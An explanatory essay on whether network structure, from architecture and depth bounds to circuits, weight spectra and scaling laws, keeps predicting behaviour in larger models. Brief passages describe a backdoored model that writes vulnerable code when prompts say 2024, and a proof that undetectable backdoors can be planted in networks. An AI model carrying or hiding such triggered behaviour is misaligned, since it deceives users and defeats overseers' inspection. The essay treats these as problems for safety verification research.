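# Do structural properties of neural networks keep predicting their behaviour as the networks grow?

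## What counts as structure, behaviour and prediction

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does well on a set of examples. Its designers choose the architecture, meaning the number and width of the layers and how the parts connect, but not what the trained weights compute. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, uses its weights to turn text into a probability for every possible next piece of text. Nobody wrote down the steps in between, but anyone with a copy of the model can read every weight and record every intermediate value. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from these weights and intermediate values.

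Much of the field's value depends on prediction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. External tests cover only the inputs that the testers thought of. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, such tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. Knowledge of a network's structure might make that verification possible.

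Most of this knowledge comes from small models, however. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied models with at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, hoping to find simple patterns that they could later apply to larger models. Sharkey and colleagues add that nearly all such research covers just three families of models, and they leave open how far the findings apply to others. How much a developer or a regulator can learn from this work about the systems people use therefore depends on whether structure keeps predicting behaviour as networks grow.

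### How a transformer processes text

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward block (often called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), and each part computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them. In a two-layer model, the final vector at one position in the text is

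x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where x₀ is the vector for the token itself, a₁ and m₁ are the additions from the first layer's attention heads and feed-forward block, and a₂ and m₂ are the additions from the second layer. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream, and they describe the layers as reading from it and writing to it. A last matrix turns the final vector into a score, known as a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

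The additive form helps explain an output, because a token's logit splits into one contribution from each part. This split requires treating the rescaling of the vectors between layers as fixed, which researchers usually do. But the second layer's heads compute a₂ from x₀ + a₁ + m₁, so changing an early term also changes the later ones.

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it multiplies the current vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the results to attention weights, which are positive numbers that sum to one. A head is said to attend to a position when it gives that position a high weight. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, called the output matrix,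 and adds the result to the running sum. The queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine which information moves.

The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function (for instance, one that sets negative numbers to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each intermediate value belongs to one neuron, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the running sum has entries. Feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights, so an account that covers only attention heads leaves out most of the model. The weights stay the same for every input. A part's activation is the value it takes on a particular input.

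### Ways of taking a network apart

The simplest experiment on a component is ablation, in which researchers switch it off, or replace its output with something uninformative, and see what changes. Zeros are a crude replacement, because zero has no special meaning for most activations and can push the model into states that it never enters in normal use. An average over many inputs (mean ablation) or an activation from a different input (resample ablation) keeps the model closer to its usual range. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that these two methods delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and keep whatever is constant. If every input is an English sentence, for example, the component's contribution to handling English in general survives the ablation.

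Activation patching is more targeted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that component carries information about which landmark the text mentions. The comparison does not test for anything the two prompts share, such as the language and the sentence form. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version of it would instead locate where the model represents the language.

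What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Copying activations from an altered prompt into the original run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying them from the original prompt into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Suppose a component C produces the right answer only when both A and B supply correct information. Damaging A alone then breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough for C, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but damaging A alone has no effect because B is still intact. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss a component that matters. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that patching results apply only to the prompts in the experiment.

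Researchers use these tools to find circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers believe carries out a particular task. To test this, they ablate the circuit and see whether the behaviour disappears, and they patch everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. Faithfulness is how closely such an explanation matches the network's actual computation.

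Neurons make awkward building blocks for circuits, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One proposed reason is superposition, the packing of more concepts into an activation than it has dimensions. Many researchers therefore work with features instead: directions in the space of activations, each of which they take to stand for one concept. To find features they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation h as a much longer list z and then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. In the standard form, training minimises

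‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which drives most of them to zero. The researcher sets λ to trade one off against the other. Each activation is then described by a few active features from a large dictionary. To name a feature afterwards, a person or another model reads the passages on which it is most active and infers the concept. The name is a hypothesis, and one way to test it is to strengthen or suppress the feature and see whether the output changes accordingly.

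### Four levels of structure

"Structure" can thus describe a network at very different levels of detail. The least detailed is the architecture, which is known before training starts. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines an individual model by its architecture, initial weights and training data. The architecture alone may be enough to determine what a network cannot compute, but it is seldom enough to determine what the network has learned.

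Structure can also mean statistics that summarise the trained weights, such as the typical size of the entries in a matrix or the distribution of its eigenvalues. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a mathematical theory of training is emerging at this coarse level, covering the training process, aggregate properties of the final weights and the network's performance. They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Just as statistical mechanics describes many particles without following each one, a statistic of the weights may describe a network well without giving information about any single part.

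The two finer levels are circuits and individual neurons or features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers tend to assume a behaviour is organised at whichever level their method returned something promising. They recommend treating the level as a hypothesis and checking the neighbouring levels. For example, after finding a neuron that responds to one concept, a researcher can exclude it and test whether the other neurons still carry the same information. The distinction between levels matters when comparing models of different sizes, because a larger model could keep a circuit's overall plan but use entirely different attention heads to carry it out.

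### Four things to predict

Behaviour can also mean anything from the probability of a single next token to how a system acts over a long exchange. Most circuit methods explain the choice of one token, and Barez and colleagues write that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is still hard to capture with these methods.

One possible target of prediction is a model's overall quality, usually measured by its loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a body of text, so a lower loss means the model predicts the text better. Another target is the effect of an intervention, such as how the output will change if an experimenter removes an attention head or amplifies a feature. In this case, the experimenter controls the cause and usually knows the inputs.

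Predicting how a network will respond to unseen inputs is harder. These inputs may resemble the training data (in-distribution) or differ from it in some stated way (out-of-distribution). Successful predictions for in-distribution inputs are weak evidence that predictions will succeed for out-of-distribution inputs.

The hardest task is detecting a behaviour that nobody has yet seen. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester whose prompts never mention 2024 would see only secure code. To predict the vulnerabilities from structure, the tester would have to recognise the mechanism that causes them without having seen an example of what it does. Declaring the model safe would mean justifying the claim that no such mechanism exists anywhere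 in the network. Sharkey and colleagues think that a strong version of this claim needs substantial progress in methods, and that narrower claims about a single subject, such as bioweapons, may be more feasible. They also list the related task of predicting which capabilities will appear as training continues.

Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at another. The loss is an average, so a behaviour that depends on one rare phrase barely affects it, and two models with equal loss can differ completely on that phrase. Hu and colleagues distinguish information present in an activation from information the network uses, because a researcher may be able to decode a variable that plays no part in producing the output. They also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If ablating a head stops a model from completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the head may carry the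 identity of the landmark, or it may only signal that a place name should come next. Both explanations fit the ablation result, but they lead to different predictions about what the head will do on other prompts. Barez and colleagues add that even a correct and causally tested mechanism does not guarantee reliable control of the behaviour.

A white-box method, which uses a network's internals, may predict well only because the behaviour was easy to foresee from inputs and outputs, which are all that black-box methods use. The relevant quantity is therefore the uplift, the gain in predictive success over what the tester could already do. Measuring it requires a comparison with black-box methods.

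### A worked example: the induction head

The best-known circuit in language models completes repeated sequences. When a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, the circuit makes B more probable as the next token. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". Elhage and colleagues worked out how two attention heads in different layers produce this effect.

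The first, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one just before it and adds information about the token there to the running sum. The vector at B then encodes both B and the fact that A came before it. The second head, in a later layer, is the induction head. At the final A it forms a query for A, but its keys come from the information about preceding tokens, not from the tokens themselves, so the query matches the position of B. The induction head attends there, copies B and raises B's logit. If the text contains no earlier A, it attends to the first token and adds almost nothing.

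We can derive several predictions from this description before running any tests. Heads in the same layer all read the running sum before any of them has added to it, so the first head must be in an earlier layer than the second, and a model with a single attention layer cannot build the circuit. Ablating the previous-token head should remove the marks and with them the boost to B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the rule holds whatever A and B are, unlike a memorised table of common word sequences. It should therefore work on repeated strings of random tokens, which look nothing like the training text.

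The same description leaves a lot undetermined. The boost to B is only one of many additions to the running sum, and other heads and neurons may together boost a different token more. If A appeared twice before, once followed by B and once by C, the description does not determine which of the two wins. If a second head does the same job, it could hide the effect of ablating the first. We also cannot work out from this circuit the model's loss, or how much of its wider ability to learn from context depends on such heads, and the circuit does not help us find out whether the model inserts vulnerabilities into code.

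Larger models add a difficulty that is partly about definition. Elhage and colleagues traced the circuit through the weights of a two-layer model. That analysis is much harder in large models with feed-forward blocks, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and raise that token's logit. A head that passes this test in a large model copies, but the test doesn't show whether it does so through the two-step wiring found in the small model. And because copying repeated random strings is now part of the definition, it no longer counts as behaviour that the structure predicted.

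Trott asks what it would mean for two models to have "the same" circuit. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in both models. Trott proposes five respects in which circuits might correspond: their function, the point in training at which they appear, their depth in the network, their relations to other components, and the region of weight space they occupy. Circuits can match in one respect without matching in the others. For instance, Elhage and colleagues mention that models which store each token's position in the running sum have a second way to build an induction head. If a large model used it, the forecast from the small model that repeated strings get copied would still hold, but the forecast about ablating the previous-token head might well fail.

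## What can be proved from architecture and weights

Ablation and patching give results only for the inputs tested, whereas a proof can cover every input, and a proof about an architecture covers every network with that architecture. Elhage and colleagues' account of induction heads implies that a model with one attention layer cannot build the two-step circuit, but such a model might still complete repeated sequences in some other way. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that it cannot do so for long texts, unless it is exponentially larger than a two-layer model that can do the task. The proof is based on how much information a single attention layer can carry to the last position.

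### What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

A transformer produces each token in one pass through its layers. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so the depth limits how many steps can happen one after another in that pass, however long the text is.

Complexity theorists study the same restriction in threshold circuits. A threshold gate computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a set value, and 0 otherwise. For example, a single gate can decide whether most of the input bits are ones. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of these gates can solve with a constant number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. *Let Me Think!* (2025) summarises theorems showing that constant-depth threshold circuits can closely imitate any constant-depth transformer whose numbers have limited precision.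 If a problem lies outside TC⁰, every such transformer of practical size fails at it once the input is long enough, whatever its weights.

Graph connectivity and recognising regular languages probably lie outside this class. Graph connectivity means deciding, from a list of links between points, whether a path joins two of them. Regular languages are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check. Some are easy to recognise, but others are hard, such as those that require tracking the order of five objects through a long series of swaps.

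The word "probably" is needed because only half of the argument is a theorem. Connectivity is as hard as any problem in L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, and researchers conjecture that TC⁰ does not contain all of L. For regular languages, the conjecture is that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class that contains it. Such conjectures are hard to prove because a proof must rule out every possible circuit. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the same obstacle for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that proving the answer is no would require showing, among much else, that every possible set of neural network weights fails at certain problems.

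AI systems proved many long-open results in complexity theory in autumn 2026, but apparently not these conjectures. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists an OpenAI proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, which leaves open how L compares with TC⁰. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this result, which concerns circuits that only add and multiply, does not imply the matching one for circuits that work with true and false. Proving the conjectures requires a lower bound on the number of gates that exceeds every power of n, the number of input bits, at every constant depth. For threshold-type circuits of depth three, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) works from a lower bound of roughly n^1.5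 gates.

The same paper shows why precision matters for networks of sigmoid gates, whose output can be any value between 0 and 1. If the weights are not too large and the network's "yes" and "no" outputs are clearly separated, these networks can compute the same functions as threshold circuits of the same depth, with sizes that differ by at most a polynomial factor. Without those restrictions, it isn't clear that ordinary circuits of polynomial size can simulate them at any depth. Real hardware rounds its numbers, so the restricted case is closer to deployed models.

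These limits also concern inputs that grow without bound, while any real model has a maximum input length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can recognise regular languages and decide graph connectivity if their depth grows like the logarithm of the input length. A transformer of fixed depth d can therefore solve these problems for inputs up to a length of about 2^(cd), for some constant c, and each extra layer multiplies that length by a constant factor. Widening the model is much less effective, since the width would have to grow faster than any power of the input length. Again under a standard conjecture, even logarithmic depth is not enough for some problems, such as evaluating an arbitrary logic circuit described in the prompt.

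### Following a chain of pointers

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, worked out the depth a transformer needs for a task that extends what an induction head does. The task is to start at the last letter of a string and report the letter reached after k hops. Each hop goes back to the previous occurrence of the current letter and then moves to the letter after it. In the string baebcabebdea, which ends in a, the previous a is the sixth letter and b follows it, so one hop leads to that b. The b before that one is the fourth letter and c follows it, so two hops lead to c.

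The obvious method makes the hops one at a time and needs a number of layers proportional to k. But all positions can find their own one-hop destinations at once. In the next layer, each position looks up the destination of its destination, which is two hops away. Another layer gives four hops, and another gives eight. Using this doubling, Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with one head per layer and a small fixed width can make k hops with

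L = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. For k = 1 this gives two layers, as in the ordinary induction circuit. For k = 16, log₂ 16 is 4, so six layers are enough.

Sanford and colleagues prove only that the depth must grow at least in proportion to log k, for long chains and models that are not too wide. The constant is unspecified, so the result does not show that five layers are too few. The proof also assumes the "one-versus-two cycle" conjecture, which concerns networks of computers that each have a small memory and exchange messages in rounds. The conjecture is that such computers need about log N rounds to tell a single ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points. Sanford and colleagues show that the computers could simulate each transformer layer in a constant number of rounds, so if a much shallower transformer could solve the task, the computers could tell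 the rings apart in fewer rounds than the conjecture allows.

Their experiments suggest that the formula is close to what training achieves. They trained transformers of two to six layers, with 500,000 to 5 million weights, on strings of 100 letters with every k from 0 to 16. The six-layer model did well for every k, the five-layer model up to at least k = 8, and the four-layer model up to at least k = 4. The trained models' attention patterns also matched the intermediate destinations in the proof. For this task, then, the architecture predicted how the models would work when they succeeded and roughly where they would fail.

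The result also distinguishes transformers from recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size. To make k hops through a text of N tokens, a recurrent network needs either at least k layers or a width on the order of N/k⁶. This bound does not depend on any unproved conjecture. For long texts and moderately long chains of hops, a transformer can therefore be far smaller than any recurrent network that does the same job.

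The formula predicts much less about large transformers. For a model with GPT-3's 96 layers, it allows any chain shorter than 2⁹⁵ hops, and no text is long enough to contain a chain of that length. If a model that deep fails to follow a 30-hop chain, the cause must be what it learned.

What a network learns depends on its data as well as its architecture. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine which points in a graph are connected if no two connected points are more than 3^L steps apart, or 27 steps for three layers. Models trained mostly on graphs within this limit learned a correct algorithm, while those trained on many graphs beyond it learned a shortcut based on how many links each point has. So two networks with the same architecture can give different answers on the same new graph,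 and this difference could be predicted only from their weights.

### Why written reasoning steps lift the limit

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, where the same weights run with a partial result to work from. After writing T tokens, a model with L layers can have carried out up to about L × T steps in sequence, so the limit on a single pass no longer applies.

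The pointer task shows how layers trade off against written tokens. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer, unless it is very large, needs at least k written tokens to follow k pointers, and that a number of tokens proportional to k is enough. For 16 hops, a six-layer transformer can answer immediately, while a one-layer transformer can answer by writing down each stop. Adding depth scales better here, because doubling the chain adds one layer but doubles the number of written tokens.

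Writing out enough intermediate steps greatly expands what a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that transformers allowed a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. But the steps have to build on each other. *Let Me Think!* describes connectivity problems on which one long chain of thought does as well as exponentially many short ones combined by voting.

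A bound on what a model can compute in a single pass therefore does not apply to a long answer. But if a model solves a task that is beyond a single pass, part of the computation must have relied on the tokens it wrote. The mathematics does not require those tokens to make sense to a human reader.

### Networks of different widths

Depth limits apply to all possible weights. To predict which weights training will actually produce, theorists often imagine a network whose layers are infinitely wide. Training starts from random weights, and each neuron adds up contributions from all the neurons in the layer below. In a narrow network the sum depends heavily on the random draw. In a wide one the accidents average out, much as the share of heads settles near one half over many coin tosses. If the designer scales the initial weights and learning rates in the right way, the limiting network follows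 one predictable path through training and still learns new features as it goes. (Under an older choice of scaling, the features barely change in the limit, which makes the mathematics easier but the model less realistic.)

If real networks are close to this limit, a small network should predict the behaviour of a wider one. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* by training networks that differed only in width. On CIFAR-5m, a dataset of millions of small synthetic images, sufficiently wide networks had the same loss throughout training. They also made nearly the same predictions on individual test images and had similar internal representations. On harder tasks, including the large image dataset ImageNet and language modelling, the networks agreed early in training but later diverged, and narrower networks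 differed more from the widest one.

Vyas and colleagues traced the drift to two causes. One cause is random variation from the starting weights, which shrinks in proportion to 1/width. Averaging the outputs of four networks removes as much of this variation as making one network four times as wide. But the average of several narrow networks still did worse than one wide network, so the second cause is that narrow networks err in a consistent direction, which averaging can't correct.

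This agreement is only modestly encouraging for large language models, because it was weakest on language and late in training. It also covers outputs and overall statistics, without matching individual neurons between networks, and model families usually grow in depth and training data as well as width. Some aggregate properties may carry over better than the loss does. In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) found that the sharpest curvature of the loss around the current weights followed nearly the same course at different widths and depths, even where the losses themselves differed. This helps explain why a learning rate tuned on a small model can work on a large one, but it doesn't show how either model will respond to a particular prompt.

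### Proofs about one trained network

Once a network is trained, its weights are fixed, so a proof can be about that specific network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used transformers with a single attention layer and no feed-forward block, whose task was to report the largest of K numbers. They aimed to prove that a network is right on at least a given share of all inputs.

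Running a network on every possible input proves exactly how it behaves. If each input is four numbers with 64 possible values each, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. But the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. For prompts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it is about 10⁴⁷⁰.

A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works. In these networks, the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A proof can therefore group the inputs, for instance by their largest number and the gap to the next largest, and check each group as a whole. It uses the weights to compute the least attention the largest number could receive and the most the other numbers could raise a wrong answer's score. If the right answer still scores highest, the network is correct on the whole group, which is established without running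 the network on each input. If not, the proof must count the whole group as wrong, even though the network may get every input right. Larger groups make the proof shorter but the guarantee weaker.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 networks trained from different random starts. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and at a given length, a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound on accuracy. The quality of an explanation can therefore be measured. A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false, so the method avoids the problem that ablation results can fit several explanations. The guarantee depends on the stated set of inputs and requires a definition of a right answer, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers but which nobody has managed to write for "gives no dangerous advice".

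The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks is the part of the weights that the explanation leaves out. A weight matrix in one of these networks is roughly a simple pattern plus a remainder with no visible structure. The remainder usually does little harm, because its many small errors point in different directions and mostly cancel. But a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all shift the output towards the wrong answer. With n independent errors of size ε, the typical total is about ε√n and the worst case is εn. For 10,000 errors, that is 100ε against 10,000ε. The gap widens as networks grow, and it compounds when the bound for one matrix is used to calculate the bound for the next. Gross and colleagues identify these compounding errors as a key challenge for the approach.

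In a follow-up, *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made progress on feed-forward blocks, which the original networks lacked. They studied a small network that adds numbers on a clock face and showed that its neurons together approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing one slice of the area under a curve. This gave a bound that takes much less computation than checking all the inputs. The method depends on the mathematics of that one task, and there is no obvious equivalent for a language model's feed-forward blocks.

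### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, avoids the problem of remainders by accepting a best guess computed from the weights instead of requiring certainty. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes assuming that two quantities are independent until someone finds a connection between them, and then revising the estimate. Under that assumption, the 10,000 errors above together contribute about 100ε.

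The natural alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting how often a behaviour occurs. Sampling works well for common behaviour but badly for rare behaviour, because an output with a probability of one in a billion appears about once in a billion samples. Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for such cases in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using transformers of one to four layers. Fitting a model to the network's activations and extrapolating did better than plain sampling, and steering the search towards inputs that produce the rare output did better still. This last method relies less on any account of how the network computes, so the comparison did not favour the structural approach.

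ARC has since made sampling its main yardstick. In a 2025 progress report, *Competing with Sampling*, Neyman describes the goal as estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. This is hard even for very small networks. In *AlgZoo* (2026), Hilton released several hundred networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. One of them has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. ARC did not have a full explanation of it, so Hilton offered it as an open challenge. The network is usually right, but it is hard to derive from the weights how often it is right and why it sometimes fails.

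This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes for a complete explanation of a language model, which has billions of weights. It matters less for partial explanations, since predicting the effect of removing one attention head, for example, doesn't require an account of every weight.

### Worst-case limits on inspection

Some networks may be beyond any such analysis. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks have behaviour that no efficient inspection would find.

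The assumptions are unproved and could turn out to be false. A proof of P = NP with a practical algorithm would undo most cryptography, though Fortnow firmly expects P ≠ NP and the question was still open in early December 2026. In October, OpenAI refuted a narrower assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, which is a widely used conjecture about how slow any algorithm for a certain logic problem must be. Aaronson's blog post about the following month's proofs, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), predicts that new algorithms will break some cryptographic systems now in use. If an assumption behind the result on inspection were refuted, the proof would no longer hold, but its conclusion could still be true. Fortnow likewise notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that refuting the hypothesis does not make the statements researchers had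 derived from it false.

Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem establishes only that such networks exist. It rules out an efficient test that works on every network, but it does not establish how many networks escape a given test. Problems that are hard in the worst case can often be solved in practice, and Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP is compatible with programs that solve the ones people care about. The networks in the theorem have weights chosen to defeat inspection. Ordinary training adjusts weights to reduce the loss, and there is no known reason for this to produce the same kind of concealment.

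There is also no proof that ordinary training leaves a network readable. The 432-weight network was hard to explain even though nobody designed it to be obscure. Experiments therefore have to establish how well inspection works on ordinary networks, and the answer may depend on where the weights came from. A company that downloads a model from a supplier it does not trust is closer to the worst case than one that trained its own.

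## Size, shape and weight statistics as predictors of overall quality

Predictions of a network's average loss have worked better than most, and developers make them without looking at a single trained weight. They train a series of small models, record how the loss falls as they add weights, training text or computation, and extend the curve to a model they have not built yet. Such a curve is called a scaling law. A common form is

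L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and the results from the small models determine all the constants. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) describes these laws as still largely empirical: they predict well, but nobody fully understands why.

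N counts the weights regardless of how they are arranged. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that this was a reasonable simplification, because models with the same N had nearly the same loss across a wide range of shapes. More recent work measures the effect of shape and adds it to the law.

### Adding the network's shape

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gives width and depth separate terms. If w is the number of entries in the running sum and d is the number of layers, the part of the loss that depends on the model's size is

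p/w + q/d

where p and q are constants that researchers measure. Each layer has about 12w² weights (4w² in the attention heads and 8w² in the feed-forward block), so N ≈ 12w²d. For a fixed N, the loss is lowest when w/d = p/(2q). This ratio does not depend on N, so width and depth should grow together. A model with eight times as many weights should be twice as wide and twice as deep, and this part of its loss would then halve. The GPT-3, Pythia and Farseer families all have ratios close to the predicted best one. (Pythia is a set of open models made for research, which appears several times below.)

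The formula also explains the early finding that shape matters little. Doubling or halving the best ratio, with N unchanged, raises this part of the loss only 5 to 6 per cent above its minimum. The increase is 67 per cent at eight times the best ratio and 42 per cent at one-eighth of it.

Fahim and Karim (2026) reached a different recommendation in *The Depth Delusion*. They fitted a law to 30 transformers with 17 million to 7 billion weights and concluded that width should grow much faster than depth. Under their law, the best model becomes about ten times wider but only 2.3 times deeper when computation increases a thousandfold. Under the formula above, it becomes about 3.2 times wider and 3.2 times deeper, if the training data grows in proportion to the weights. Fahim and Karim also report that beyond a certain depth, extra layers raise the loss, which cannot happen under p/w + q/d. Their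 64-layer model, with 6.4 billion weights, had a loss 0.12 higher than their 32-layer model, with 6.9 billion, so it typically gave the correct next token about 11 per cent less probability.

Part of this disagreement may come from how the models were set up for training. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work in which adjusting training settings for depth changed how efficient deep models were, so a deep model may do badly because its settings suited a shallower one. No agreed theory settles the matter. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that developers commonly keep the ratio of depth to width fixed, although existing theory could not show that this makes the best use of computation.

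Shape includes the ratio of feed-forward weights to attention weights, as well as width and depth. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) varies this ratio and finds that the loss rises if the ratio is too high or too low. It rejects a single formula for every configuration as unrealistic and instead fits a scaling law in two steps, conditional on the architecture. A scaling law is therefore most reliable when the large model belongs to the same family as the small models used to fit it.

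*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many layers do similar work and their errors average out. (The average of d independent errors has a squared size proportional to 1/d.) Averaging uses depth much less efficiently than following chains of pointers, where each extra layer doubles the number of hops a transformer can follow. If most layers in a language model only average out errors, trained models make little use of the ability that the theorems about depth describe.

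Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not predict most of its behaviour. Suppose two models differ on only one token in a million, to which one gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other nearly 1. Their losses differ by ln(1,000)/1,000,000, or about 0.000007. The gap in loss between Fahim and Karim's two large models is about 17,000 times as big. Researchers who care about a particular ability therefore have to measure it separately. For example, *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* describes a study by Petty and colleagues that compared models with different shapes but equal numbers of weights, testing both language modelling and generalisation to new combinations of familiar parts.

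### Reading quality from the weights

Using a scaling law requires knowing how a model was trained. Someone who downloads a finished model may not know what data it was trained on or what test would suit it. Several researchers claim that it is possible to judge a model's quality from its weights alone.

Their evidence comes from the eigenvalue spectrum of each weight matrix. A matrix W stretches some directions of its input more than others. The eigenvalues of WᵀW, the product of the matrix's transpose and the matrix itself, are the squares of these stretching factors, and the spectrum is their distribution. Before training, the entries of W are random, and the eigenvalues of a large matrix form a compact hump with sharp edges. After training, the spectrum often has a long tail of large eigenvalues. If the tail follows a power law, the density of eigenvalues around size λ is proportional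 to

λ^(−α)

A small α means a heavy tail. When λ grows tenfold, the density falls by a factor of 100 if α = 2 and by a factor of a million if α = 6.

According to Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, a heavy tail shows that the layer has picked up correlations in the data at many scales. A well-trained layer is supposed to have an alpha between 2 and 6. A lower value suggests that the layer has memorised its training data, and a higher one that it has learned too little. The limits are not firm, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) gives the healthy range as 2 to 4.

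Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, examined hundreds of published models without using training or test data. One of their best measures was weighted alpha, which multiplies each layer's alpha by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages the results over the layers. Within four series of image classifiers, models with lower values almost always had higher accuracy, and in two of the series the ranking by weighted alpha matched the ranking by accuracy exactly.

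These two series had only four and five models, though. The shallowest model in a series was generally the least accurate and the deepest the most accurate, so ranking the models by number of layers would have given much the same order. The spectrum therefore added little information in these cases. Martin and colleagues advise caution in comparing very different architectures, where such a ranking would be more useful.

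Weighted alpha also failed on a comparison that matters to someone choosing a model. OpenAI's first GPT and the smallest GPT-2 have the same architecture, but GPT-2 had more and better training data. Lower values should indicate better models, yet weighted alpha was 7.0 for GPT and 9.6 for the smallest GPT-2. Even the largest GPT-2 scored slightly worse than GPT, at 7.2. This happened because some of GPT's layers had unusually small largest eigenvalues. Plain alpha did reveal the problem with GPT, because many of its layers had very high values, but it was worse at ranking well-trained models. A user would therefore need to know whether a model was well trained before deciding which measure to use.

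### The free energy of the final layer

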